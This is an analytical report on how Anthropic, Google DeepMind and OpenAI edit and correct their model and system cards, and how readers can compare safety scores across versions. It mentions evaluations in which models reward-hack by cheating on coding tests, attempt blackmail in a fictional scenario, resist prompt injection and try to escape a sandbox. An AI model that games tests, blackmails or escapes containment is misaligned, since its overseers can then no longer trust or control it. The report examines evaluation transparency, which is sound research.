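Opus 4's harmless response rate was 1.16 percentage points lower in August than in May. Assuming Anthropic had not altered the model in the meantime, the drop came from changes to the test. Anthropic says it ran the August test only in English instead of in several languages, added policy areas and replaced a small share of the prompts. On that test, the share of harmful responses fell from 2.73% for Opus 4 to 1.24% for Opus 4.1. The May card also has a row for Opus 4 with extra biology safeguards switched on, which lists a harmless response rate of 98.76%. Using that row as the baseline would show no change, because Opus 4.1 also scored 98.76% in August.

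### What the September correction missed

The corrected copy of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) has the right numbers in the table and the old ones in a footnote. The changelog entry for 2 September mentions the footnote and adds that the correct numbers had already appeared in the addendum. But Anthropic left the caption under the table as it was in May. It still lists Opus 4 as having the best result under the anti-hack prompt, and gives the prompt's reduction in cheating as "over 9×" for Opus 4 and 4.5× for Sonnet 4. The table's figures give reductions of about 2.7× for Opus 4 and 7.3× for Sonnet 4.

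The introduction to the same chapter probably also depends on the wrong score. Anthropic writes that Opus 4 cheated 67% less than Sonnet 3.7 on average. A plain average of the six scores is about 68% lower for Opus 4 with the May figures and 61% lower with the corrected ones. Anthropic may have calculated the average differently, though the plain average reproduces its August finding that Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were level.

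One of Anthropic's biology tests measures whether a model can get past the screening meant to stop people ordering dangerous DNA. In a footnote to the addendum, Anthropic also admits that the May card showed the scores for two of the test's five criteria incorrectly. Anthropic cites the same two criteria in August as evidence that its models are still far from passing the test. The card's changelog doesn't mention the error, so a reader who relies on it would not learn that the May chart was wrong or whether Anthropic replaced it.

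The changelog does record much smaller edits. The 16 July entry notes that Anthropic changed a semicolon to a comma and added footnote 28, but it does not include the footnote's subject.

### What the addendum repeated, shortened and left out

The addendum has 22 pages, while the card has more than 120. Anthropic treated the May tests in several ways:

| Treatment in the addendum | Tests |
|---|---|
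| Run again, with scores for both models | Single harmful and harmless requests; a standard benchmark for social bias; reward hacking; automated tests in biology, AI research and cybersecurity |
| Run again, described as similar without scores | Child safety; political bias; malicious use of computer control and coding tools; prompt injection |
| Replaced with a lighter version | Alignment; model welfare |
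| Left to the May card or absent | Ambiguous requests; long conversations; the StrongREJECT jailbreak benchmark; trials with human participants; expert red-teaming; tests by government partners; a survey of Anthropic's staff |

Anthropic justifies the short document with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it tests models for catastrophic risks and which safeguards they then need. The policy requires comprehensive testing when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one tested that way. A model qualifies if automated tests in risky fields suggest a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective computing power, or if six months' worth of further training and other improvements have accumulated. Anthropic says Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so all its tests for catastrophic risk were voluntary.

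It is useful that the rule compares each update with the last comprehensively tested model, because a long series of small gains might never trigger a full assessment if Anthropic compared each update only with the one before. There is also a practical reason to skip the expensive tests. In the May trial of whether Claude helps people plan how to acquire bioweapons, the margins of error were 11 to 13 percentage points, so a repeat could hardly have detected a small improvement.

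The rule's weakness is that it measures capability, while many of the tests in a card concern behaviour, which can get worse without a gain in capability, as it did in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update. Anthropic also ran a lighter check for unexpected shifts, in which another Claude model held 1,160 simulated conversations with each of three models and a scorer rated them on eight traits. The eight did not include flattery, the fault in the GPT-4o update. Anthropic reports only that flattery seemed about equally common in both versions of Opus, based on reading some of the transcripts.

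The results of this check can't be combined with those in the May card, because Anthropic had updated both the tool and the criteria. Anthropic also warns that the absolute scores depend heavily on which scenarios the tool ran. The relative scores are more useful. They include a fall of about 25% in cooperation with serious misuse, which a footnote defines as a fall in the share of conversations that scored above 5 out of 10. The comparison of how often the models attempt blackmail in a fictional scenario has a different limitation, because it used models from late in training that were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released ones.

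### How the changelogs work

By 2026 Anthropic was putting a changelog on the second page of its cards. The one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 has four dated entries, and these are the changes that matter most for comparison:

| Date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | "OSWorld" became "OSWorld-Verified" throughout | none |
| 10 February | MMMU-Pro score changed from 70.7% to 70.6% | none |
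| 10 February | A promise about "all future models" became one about "all future frontier models" | to match the Opus 4.5 card |
| 17 February | Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) changed from 53.1% to 53.0% | better detection of cheating |
| 6 March | BrowseComp changed from 83.97% to 83.73% for one agent, and from 86.81% to 86.57% for several | better detection of cheating |

OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen, and OSWorld-Verified is a revised version of it. The entry doesn't mention a changed score, so Anthropic had probably run the revised version and mislabelled it. A reader of the first copy might have compared the score with older models' results on the original test.

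The altered promise concerns reports on the risk that a model might sabotage its work for Anthropic. With "frontier" in the sentence, Anthropic could release a smaller model that outperforms Opus 4.5 without writing such a report. Anthropic says the edit corrects a misquotation, and readers can check this because the changelog includes both wordings and names the card containing the original promise.

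The March entry shows that Anthropic corrected two BrowseComp scores in different ways. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, and a model sometimes finds a page that leaks the answer to a test question. For the single agent, Anthropic found three more such cases and marked them wrong. For the group of agents, it found eleven, blocked the leaked pages and ran those questions again, and eight answers were still correct. Both scores fell by 0.24 points, the value of three questions. Had Anthropic marked all eleven wrong, the group's score would have fallen by about 0.9 points. Anthropic re-checked only the best single-agent configuration, so the other points on its chart still depend on the older detection method.

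These entries are more useful than the one OpenAI wrote for Astra's HealthBench scores, because they include the old figures. None of the changes is large, and a reader who missed all of them would still have a fair idea of how Opus 4.6 performed.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, has one changelog entry. On 3 June, Anthropic replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget" in the section on groups of agents working together. The correction changes no scores but affects how to interpret them, since a model with an unlimited budget may do better than one that has to stop at a million tokens.

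Anthropic records a more important change in the body of the Opus 4.8 card, where it rewords the Opus 4.7 card's threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons. A model used to cross the threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team of experts, but now it must be able to substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main obstacle. Anthropic sets the two versions side by side, calls the change a clarification, and believes its earlier arguments would still hold. The new threshold looks harder to cross, because a model can help experts a great deal without being able to replace them, so a finding of "not crossed" doesn't mean quite the same thing in the two cards.

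### Finding the older copy

Anthropic corrects a card by publishing a new file at a new address, so each file is a fixed copy. The May 2025 version of the Claude 4 card, with the wrong 5%, is still online. So is an earlier copy of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, with a changelog that stops at 10 February.

The older files are hard to find from the newer ones. The changelogs don't link to previous versions, and a reader can't work out one address from another because the addresses are strings of letters and digits without a date or version number. Both copies of the Claude 4 card have "May 2025" on the cover, and both copies of the Opus 4.6 card have "February 2026". To find an earlier version, a reader needs an old link, a search engine or a saved copy like those outsiders have used to track edits to the Claude Sonnet 5 card. One source of old links is the Opus 4.1 addendum,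 which links to the Claude 4 card at two different addresses, perhaps because Anthropic had edited the card in July, but calls both simply the Claude 4 system card.

The opposite problem may be more common. Someone who follows an old link to the May version gets the wrong score, and Anthropic didn't add a notice of the correction to that file. Page references also differ between the copies, because the new changelog pushed the reward-hacking table from page 76 to page 77.

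### Full cards for later point releases

Anthropic returned to full cards for later point releases. The Opus 4.6 card has more than 210 pages, the Opus 4.7 card reportedly has 232, and the Opus 4.8 card has more than 240. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 did well enough in testing to require a comprehensive assessment under the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the length of its card depended on the model's abilities rather than its version number.

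A longer card covers more risks but doesn't necessarily make releases easier to compare. The table below compares the section headings of the Opus 4.6 card with those of the Opus 4.8 card, which came out less than four months later with one Opus release in between. Some tests that seem to have disappeared may now be under broader headings.

| Area | In both cards | Only in Opus 4.6 | Only in Opus 4.8 |
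|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Single requests; long conversations | Harder single requests; ambiguous requests | – |
| Wellbeing and bias | Child safety; self-harm; eating disorders; political bias; social bias | – | Election integrity |
| Agents | Malicious use of Claude Code and computer control; prompt-injection tests | Malicious coding outside Claude Code | Influence campaigns; a live bug bounty |
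| Alignment | Automated audit; tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs | Reward hacking in coding; tests by Apollo Research | Lying under pressure; honesty in summaries of code |
| AI research ability | – | Staff survey; two in-house sets of research tasks | An overall capability index; examples of the model's mistakes |
| Cybersecurity | CyberGym | In-house hacking challenges; Cybench | ExploitBench; Firefox exploits; OSS-Fuzz |

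Ordinary harmful requests and user wellbeing are the easiest areas to follow from one card to the other. AI research and cybersecurity, where Anthropic makes its most serious decisions, are the hardest. Some of the turnover has a good explanation. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the thresholds on its automated tests of AI research ability, so these tests could no longer rule out a dangerous level of ability by themselves. But the Opus 4.8 card has no heading for reward hacking, the subject of Anthropic's 2025 correction, so readers can't use the headings to follow that subject through to Opus 4.8.

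The capability tests changed too. In the Opus 4.6 card, 24 tests have their own heading. Fourteen of them also have one in the Opus 4.8 card, and a fifteenth, Terminal-Bench, appears there in a newer version. MMMU-Pro, whose score Anthropic had lowered by 0.1 points, is one of the nine without a heading there.

The short addendum was in some ways the better document for comparison. Most of its scores for Opus 4.1 appear next to a score for Opus 4, and its reward-hacking table has the same six columns as the May card's. But it has much less information about new risks. Anthropic could combine the two approaches by repeating a small set of unchanged tests in every card and adding whatever new ones a model needs.

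Anthropic explains in the Opus 4.8 card that it now assesses the overall danger from all its models in separate Risk Reports, and that each card covers how one new model changes the latest assessment. On catastrophic risk, then, even a card of more than 240 pages works somewhat like an addendum to that assessment.

### The Transparency Hub

Anthropic also runs a Transparency Hub, a web page that summarises each model's card in simpler language. It is organised by model, unlike OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub, which is organised by test.

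Anthropic (2025) kept some of the most important figures from the Claude 4 card in the June 2025 version of its summary. Opus 4 resisted 89% of prompt-injection attacks with safeguards and 71% without them. In the bioweapons trial, participants scored 63% with Opus 4's help and 25% with only basic internet resources. The summary left out reward hacking, one of the main problems that the card examined, so the wrong score never appeared there.

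By late 2026 the page had grown to cover more than ten models, and Anthropic (2026) had chosen different tests for almost every one. The entry for Claude Sonnet 5.5 focuses on political even-handedness and honesty, the entry for Claude Haiku 5.5 on elections and agents, and the entry for Claude Opus 5.5 on eating disorders and attempts to escape a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment). Each entry compares its model with some others, but few measures cover the whole range.

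A model's figure sometimes appears in another model's entry. In July's entry for Claude Opus 5, attackers using hidden instructions succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. The figure for its successor, Opus 5.5, is 1.0%, but it appears in the entry for Haiku 5.5. The two entries seem to describe the same benchmark, but only the Opus 5 entry names it.

The entries for the five models that Anthropic released in September and October 2026 also omit some basic facts. They don't give the model's availability, how recent its knowledge is or the hardware and software Anthropic used to build it, all of which are in the entries for Claude 4 in 2025 and Opus 5 in July 2026.

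The page has a single date at the top. In mid-2025 it read "Last updated June 3, 2025", and in a copy from 28 November 2026 it reads only "October 2, 2026". The newest model on the page, Haiku 5.5, is listed as released in October 2026, so the date may be accurate for the latest addition, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the page. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models cause harm by acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", a change it explains in its entries for later models. But the entry for Opus 5, released in July, still describes that model's risk as "very low", although Risk Reports cover every model Anthropic has at the time.

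Anthropic seems to leave most entries on the page as it wrote them at launch. The page describes both Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's most capable general release to date. This preserves what Anthropic claimed on each release day, as a fixed document would, but the page's single October date makes the old claims look current.

Some entries contain mistakes. The Claude Sonnet 5 entry attributes its results to the "Claude 4.8 system card". In the Fable 5.1 entry, the "Agentic Coding" section opens with a passage about Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model. The same passage appears in the Mythos 5 entry, where it describes a test of running covert political influence campaigns. A reader could easily mistake it for a finding about Fable 5.1's coding. The page has no changelog, so if Anthropic corrects the entry, only people with an old copy will be able to see the change.

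## Google's Gemini model cards and safety scores given as differences

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, publishes a model card for each Gemini model. The content-safety tables in these cards list only the change in score from an earlier Gemini model. An entry of "−3.9%" means that the new model broke Google's content policies 3.9 percentage points less often than the earlier one, but the table doesn't show how often either model broke them.

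Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a violation of the company's public commitments. The card, the first for the 2.5 generation, came out on 16 April. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted a governance expert who called the card "meager".

### Dates and older copies

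Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) and the first version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), published a day apart in April, do not mention later edits. When Google DeepMind revised the second card on 9 May, it added a notice that cards "may be updated from time-to-time", for example with new test results for an improved model. The notice also appears in its later cards, including *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (August 2026).

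None of these cards has a changelog. The May revision has a "last updated" date and footnotes explaining that Google had renamed one model and reordered the safety table, but it omits the old scores. The 2026 cards are dated only by month. Google DeepMind's list of cards, *Model cards*, gives one exact date per card and labels nearly all of them "Updated". That date is the day of first publication for the 2.0 Flash card, but the day of a revision, 27 June 2025, for the 2.5 Pro card.

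The list dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to 18 November 2025, the day the model launched, but Google almost certainly edited the card after that. A later copy of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says that the model "now features Deep Think mode" and that safety tests in this mode agreed with the "original" assessment. On launch day, Google was still giving Deep Think to safety testers, according to its post *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. The card's cover is still dated November 2025.

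Google also posted a copy of this card shortly before the launch and withdrew it, but someone mirrored it. The safety scores are the same in both versions, but Google later reworded several passages, including its description of the training data. In the early copy, Google DeepMind writes that the model's ability to manipulate people "did not near alert thresholds". In the later copy, it makes the weaker claim that this ability "does not reach" them. Google may have changed the wording before the official release, but the card doesn't record the change.

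Some older versions remain on Google's servers, including the May version of the 2.5 Pro card, though the list has no separate entry for that version. A third-party website has a copy of the April version.

Edits to an old card can also affect newer ones, because Google uses the later cards much like addenda. A reader of the 3.7 Flash card who wants to know which content breaks the safety policies has to go back through the cards for 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash to the 3 Pro card, which lists six kinds of harmful content.

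### The Gemini 2.5 Flash regression

In spring 2025, TechCrunch's *One of Google's recent Gemini AI models scores worse on safety* reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash had done worse than Gemini 2.0 Flash on Google's own safety tests, regressing by 4.1% on text and 9.6% on images.

Those figures are percentage points, and their importance depends on the starting rate, which Google did not publish. A rise of 4.1 points would roughly double the rate if 2.0 Flash had broken the policies on 4% of the text prompts, but would increase it by only about a tenth if 2.0 Flash had broken them on 40%.

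The press figures were for a preview dated 17 April. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), updated on 26 June, repeats them and adds figures for the final model, which had regressed further. It broke the policies 8.7 points more often than 2.0 Flash on text and 12.9 points more often on images.

Google said it had trained the 2.5 models to follow instructions more closely and refuse less. The final model's score for following instructions while remaining safe rose by 33.5 points. Staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that nearly all were either grader mistakes or "not egregious", mostly sexual or hateful content that users had explicitly requested for creative work. Both models were similarly safe in separate tests run by people outside the development team.

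This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how many of the flagged answers were grader mistakes. Subtracting one model's rate from the other's removes the effect of those mistakes only if the grader makes them equally often for both models, which it may not, because a model that refuses less produces more text for the grader to misjudge.

### The baseline in each card

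The table shows the main safety results from Google's cards, in percentage points. For the three safety columns, a negative number means fewer violations. For tone, which measures how well the model words its refusals, a positive number is an improvement.

| Model and date of card | Baseline | Text | Multilingual | Images | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash, April 2025 | 1.5 Pro 002 | −1.0 | −1.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
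| 2.5 Pro (25 March version), April 2025 | 1.5 Pro 002 | −3.6 | −2.1 | −4.2 | +5.7 |
| 2.5 Pro (25 March version), May 2025 | 1.5 Pro 002 | −7.0 | −2.14 | −0.8 | +5.7 |
| 2.5 Pro (6 May version), May 2025 | 1.5 Pro 002 | −8.6 | −1.87 | −2.8 | +7.9 |
| 2.5 Flash (17 April preview), June 2025 | 2.0 Flash | +4.1 | −0.49 | +9.6 | +10.1 |
| 2.5 Flash (final), June 2025 | 2.0 Flash | +8.7 | +1.55 | +12.9 | +12.7 |
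| 3 Pro, November 2025 | 2.5 Pro | −10.4 | +0.2 | +3.1 | +7.9 |
| 3 Flash, December 2025 | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 |
| 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 3 Pro | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.33 | +0.02 |
| 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 |
| 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 |
| 3.7 Flash, August 2026 | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 |

Since mid-2025 the baseline has been the previous model in the same tier, but some footnotes name a different model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) names 3 Pro as the baseline in the column heading but 2.5 Pro in the footnote on tone. The 3.7 Flash card has a similar footnote naming 3 Flash. Each footnote matches one in an older card, so Google probably copied them.

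Google's summaries can also be more favourable than the scores. Google writes that 3.1 Pro "outperforms" 3 Pro on safety and tone, although two of the three safety scores are slightly worse and tone improved by only 0.02 points. It then describes the results as consistent with those for 3 Pro, which is more accurate.

### Whether the differences can be added

Differences from successive model cards can be added to compare the first and last models if each card's baseline is the previous card's model and the test has stayed the same. For models A, B and C, (B − A) + (C − B) equals C − A only if B has the same score in both cards.

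The Flash models come close to meeting the first condition. From 2.0 Flash to 3.7 Flash, each baseline has the name of the previous card's model, and the text scores add up to a small rise in violations:

8.7 − 3.1 − 3.9 − 1.35 + 1.17 = +1.52

The comparison is weakest at 2.5 Flash because Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) does not identify which version was the baseline. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash* lists two previews and a general release under that name. Google discontinued the previews in July 2025, so the baseline was probably the general release, unless Google used a later version.

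The second condition is harder to meet. In every card since May 2025, Google warns that it has improved its tests and that the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. It repeats the warning almost word for word, so a reader can't tell whether or how much the tests changed each time.

The two versions of the 2.5 Pro card show how large the effect can be, since both compare the same two models, the 25 March model and 1.5 Pro 002. Between April and May, the newer model's lead on text grew from 3.6 to 7.0 points, its lead on images shrank from 4.2 to 0.8, and its gain in instruction following fell from 12.6 to 4.3. The tone score was the same, and the multilingual score differed only in rounding. Changing the tests moved the text result by 3.4 points, more than twice the 1.52-point total for the Flash models, so that total doesn't establish whether 3.7 Flash is more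 or less safe on text than 2.0 Flash.

The image scores are stronger evidence against adding the differences. In June 2025 the final 2.5 Flash broke the policies 12.9 points more often than 2.0 Flash, so 2.5 Flash's own rate was at least 12.9%, since no rate can be below zero. If the test had not changed, 3 Flash's rate would have been at least 10.6%, and so would the rates of 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Flash, because Google reports no change in image safety for any of them. Four models in a row with the same rate above 10% would be an odd coincidence. More likely, all four had almost no violations and the test could no longer tell them apart, which would mean that the test or its grader had changed considerably since June 2025.

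The baselines for the Pro models don't match either. The May card ends with the 6 May preview, while the baseline for 3 Pro is "Gemini 2.5 Pro", presumably the version that Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* dates to 17 June. Adding the text scores for the 6 May preview, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro gives a fall of 18.9 points since 1.5 Pro 002, but leaves out any change between May and June. For that total to be right, 1.5 Pro 002 must have broken the policies on at least 18.9% of the prompts, which is possible on a hard test, but Google doesn't give the rate in these cards.

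The differences in one row can't be added across the two generations because Google changed what it measured. It measured instruction following in the cards for 2.0 and 2.5 models, then measured unjustified refusals instead from 3 Pro onwards.

Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps by running the old models, because Google withdraws them. Google Cloud listed 16 October 2026 as the retirement date for 2.5 Pro, the baseline for 3 Pro.

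### What readers gain and lose

Google reports each Gemini safety score as a difference from a baseline model's score, which prevents readers from mistakenly comparing scores from different tests, as Anthropic's readers could with Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Google doesn't describe how it produces the baseline score, but the new figures it gave in May for the 25 March model suggest that it reran 1.5 Pro 002 on the revised test. Someone deciding whether to move from 3.6 Flash to 3.7 Flash therefore gets a fair comparison on text safety, although Google gives no sample size or margin of error for the 1.17-point rise.

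Because Google's Gemini model cards give safety scores as differences from a baseline model, readers can't see how safe either model is, how close the test is to saturation, or whether the baseline's own score has changed since its card came out. OpenAI's successive cards show the rise in GPT-5.3 Instant's score for hate, but Google's tables would not show a similar rise.

Google publishes full scores for capability tests in the same cards, so readers can check whether a model's score has changed from one card to the next. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests coding in a command line, 3.6 Flash scored 78.0% in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) and 78.0% again as the baseline in a card published a month later. Its scores on chart reading and long documents also match. If Google printed both models' violation rates, readers could check safety scores the same way and still work out the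 difference.

### Previews, Deep Think and frontier safety

Google's preview names can move from one model to another. In April 2025 "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" meant the 25 March model. In May Google renamed that model "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and gave the preview name to the 6 May version. Google explained the switch in a footnote and put the two models side by side, so a reader of the May card can compare them.

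Deep Think is a mode in which the model explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, much like OpenAI's Pro versions. The first version has its own document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, but Gemini 3 Deep Think has no entry on the list of cards. Google reported its safety results only in two sentences added to the 3 Pro card. These sentences contain no figures or date.

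The missing date matters because Google upgraded Deep Think substantially. The mode scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, when Google first offered it with code execution. On 12 February 2026, 9to5Google (2026) reported 84.6% for the new version. Google DeepMind (2026) published the methods behind the upgrade's benchmark scores, but a reader can't tell whether the sentences in the 3 Pro card apply to the upgraded mode.

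The 3.1 Pro card, dated a week later, has much more detail. Google ran most of its frontier-safety tests in Deep Think mode and tested cybersecurity both with and without it. The model's cybersecurity performance, adjusted for the cost of the extra computation, was considerably worse with Deep Think.

Google's frontier-safety results concern severe harm, and it reports them separately from the content-safety differences. It tests whether a model has reached "critical capability levels", at which it could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards, and sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. The location of the results has varied:

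| Model | Where the frontier-safety results are |
|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro | in the card from May 2025 |
| 2.5 Flash | inferred from 2.5 Pro |
| 3 Pro | summary in the card, details in a separate report |
| 3 Flash | inferred from 3 Pro |
| 3.1 Pro | in the card, which links to the 3 Pro report for details |
| 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash | inferred from 3.1 Pro, with extra cybersecurity tests |
| 3.7 Flash | in the card, with a separate report promised "shortly" |

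Some of these results are easier to follow over time than the content scores, because Google gives actual scores. On RE-Bench, which compares models with human experts on AI research tasks, the average rose from 0.73 for the 25 March version of 2.5 Pro to 1.04 for 3 Pro and 1.27 for 3.1 Pro. The 3 Pro score is in the 3.1 Pro card. On stealth tests, 2.5 Pro solved two of five challenges and 3 Pro solved one of four, so a reader can at least see that the number of challenges changed.

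Inferring a Flash model's safety from a Pro model works only while the Pro model is at least as capable in the risky fields. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) and the 3.6 Flash card, Google argued that 3.1 Pro still met this condition. In August, Google tested 3.7 Flash directly and found that the model had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though not the critical level. The larger 3.1 Pro had stayed below the alert threshold in February, but Google revised its framework in April, so the two findings may not be based on the same test.

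## Saved copies and outside change trackers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all edit safety documents after publishing them, and none of them gives readers a full list of earlier versions. Outsiders fill part of this gap. Archives and individual readers save copies, tracking services report edits, and researchers score what companies disclose or test the models.

### The copies of the GPT-5 card

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card is available as a PDF, as a page on the company's Deployment Safety site, and as a paper on the public archive arXiv. The card's landing page on OpenAI's main website links to related articles.

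A downloaded PDF preserves the wording, tables and page numbers. A link to a PDF is less reliable because the website's owner can put a new file at the same address. The Deployment Safety page is easier to search, but OpenAI can edit it at any time, as it did with the GPT-5.2 update.

arXiv gives every revision a number and a date and keeps the earlier ones online, so nobody can quietly replace a text there. But it can only preserve what someone uploaded. The identifier of the GPT-5 deposit dates from January 2026, five months after the card came out, so the deposit is evidence of what OpenAI published at launch only if it matches a copy from August 2025.

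The three texts share a title, but it is unconfirmed whether they match word for word. A reader can check the score tables, figure numbers and any dated additions for differences. It is also unconfirmed whether OpenAI made the arXiv deposit. arXiv accepts papers from people who submit on an author's behalf, so a reader would need to check who submitted it in the submission history rather than rely on the list of authors.

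The address a paper cites affects what later readers can check. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, cites the GPT-5 card by its landing page, which OpenAI edited at least twice that September. He cites a preprint by two other researchers as "version 2", so his readers can still open the text he used, even though the researchers have since issued a version dated September 2026. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* cites OpenAI's October 2025 addendum by the address of the PDF, which is safer than a landing page, but OpenAI could still change or remove the file.

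### What text copies leave out

A saved copy can preserve a document's prose but lose its results. The mirrored copy of the Safety Evaluations Hub has OpenAI's descriptions of the tests but no scores. At least one text copy of the August 2026 document on GPT-5.6 lacks most of its score tables. Someone with only that copy could learn that GPT-5.6 Sol's results were comparable except on gore, but not how far the gore score had fallen.

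The Hub's scores probably disappeared because of how the page worked. Visitors chose a test and a set of models, so the numbers may have loaded separately from the text, and a tool that saves only the text would miss them. The reason the tables are missing from the GPT-5.6 copy is less clear, because fuller copies of the same document include them.

PDFs have preserved results better where a comparison is possible. The PDF of OpenAI's October 2025 addendum kept its score tables, and both copies of Anthropic's Claude 4 card include the reward-hacking table. The Hub has no known PDF, so eWEEK's ranges remain the best public record of its launch scores.

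These few copies don't establish how well large web archives kept the same pages. A reader who finds an archived copy should check that the tables are there before citing it. Someone saving a page like the Hub would need to save the view for each test separately.

### What a change tracker catches

ConductAtlas publishes a record whenever a page it tracks changes. Its dated captures helped date the Deployment Safety site, but its records of two system cards, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, are less informative.

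In July 2026 ConductAtlas logged 251 modified sentences in Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, along with one added and one removed. According to its *Anthropic — Claude Sonnet 5 System Card* (2026), most of the edits were to spacing, punctuation and page breaks. The important change was a new changelog, whose only entry was for a 10 July edit to the section on BrowseComp, a web-research test whose scores Anthropic had corrected in an earlier card. The summary mentions a recipe for reproducing the result through Anthropic's public API, but not whether the score changed.

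The large number probably comes from the way software extracts text from PDFs. A new changelog pushes the rest of the document down, so sentences break across lines and pages in different places, and a program that compares the extracted text counts each of them as modified. Readers can't confirm this because the service's comparison page shows no text. On that page, ConductAtlas (2026) gives the figure of 251 but also says it captured both versions as PDFs, which "cannot be text-compared".

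A tracker's dates may also not show exactly when a document changed. ConductAtlas lists 14 July as both the detection date and the "effective date", four days after the date in Anthropic's changelog. Its previous capture was from 8 July. Either it didn't check the card every day or Anthropic posted the new file some days after the changelog date. Any edit that Anthropic made and reversed between the two captures would be missing from ConductAtlas's record.

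Each record also includes a hash for the old version and another for the new one. Each hash is a string of 64 characters that a program calculates from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. Someone with an old copy of the card could use the hash to check whether it is the version that ConductAtlas captured, if the service calculated the hash from the file itself rather than from extracted text. A hash can't be turned back into the document, so it can't replace a saved copy.

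#### Edits that were not edits to the card

In its September 2026 record, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed a reference to an article called "The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead" and added links to three other articles. The reference was almost certainly part of a list of related reading on the landing page, not the card itself, because the card dates from August 2025 and the incident from July 2026. A hurried reader might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had deleted a security incident from the card.

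On 5 and 7 September the service created at least seven records of similar changes to OpenAI pages, covering the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 cards, the Frontier Governance Framework and the general safety page. Their summaries describe changes to links or layout. The most useful, ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026), describes the "Load more" button that shortened OpenAI's visible list of cards.

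A more serious limitation is that the service tracked the landing page, not the full card. OpenAI could change a score in the PDF or on the Deployment Safety site without changing the landing page. Tracking can also fail when a company publishes a correction as a new file at a new address, as Anthropic does, unless the tracked address leads to the latest file.

ConductAtlas rates each record's severity and direction. It rated the severity of all seven September records and the Sonnet 5 record "low", and the direction "neutral" wherever the full record is available. The ratings are the service's own, and its explanations concern consumers' rights, data and obligations. By that standard, a corrected test score might well be rated "low" too, even if it reversed a comparison between two models. The fuller analysis requires a subscription, so readers often have only the free summary. The ratings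 are therefore a poor filter for anyone comparing safety results, who would do better to open the document and look for a changelog.

### Fixing the companies and the questions

The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks each developer the same 100 questions and publishes the answers, rather than following every edit. This gives the public a dated record of what each company disclosed. The Index itself also changes, so comparing its results over time raises the same problem as comparing the developers' documents.

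*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* kept all 100 questions, called indicators, and the standard for earning a point. The average score rose from 37 to 58. But the index also replaced its own search for public information with reports that it asked companies to submit. The paper reports that companies disclosed something new on an average of 16.6 indicators during this process, so the new method increased transparency as well as measuring it.

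Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 9 were unchanged, and 36 came from rewording, splitting or merging old ones. The researchers made some indicators stricter. For instance, a developer could previously earn a point for describing a model's abilities in general terms, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. They also scored four companies for the first time and wrote the reports for six companies that didn't submit their own.

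The average transparency score fell from 58 to 40.69, but the drop is smaller when the same companies are compared. The averages in the last two rows below are calculated from the companies' individual scores.

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored in each year | 58 | 40.7 | −17 |
| The nine companies scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
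| The seven of those nine that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5, which explains much of the difference between the first two rows. The third row leaves out Anthropic and Mistral, whose 2025 reports the researchers prepared. Reports the researchers wrote scored about half as high as those from companies, partly because a company can disclose information that outsiders could not find.

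Even the smallest of these falls is not a clean measure, because the questions still differ. It also doesn't mean that little changed. Seven of the nine companies scored lower in 2025, while IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16. Meta lost 29 points, falling from 60 to 31. The 2025 text also gives Meta's fall that year as 23 points, but that is its fall since 2023.

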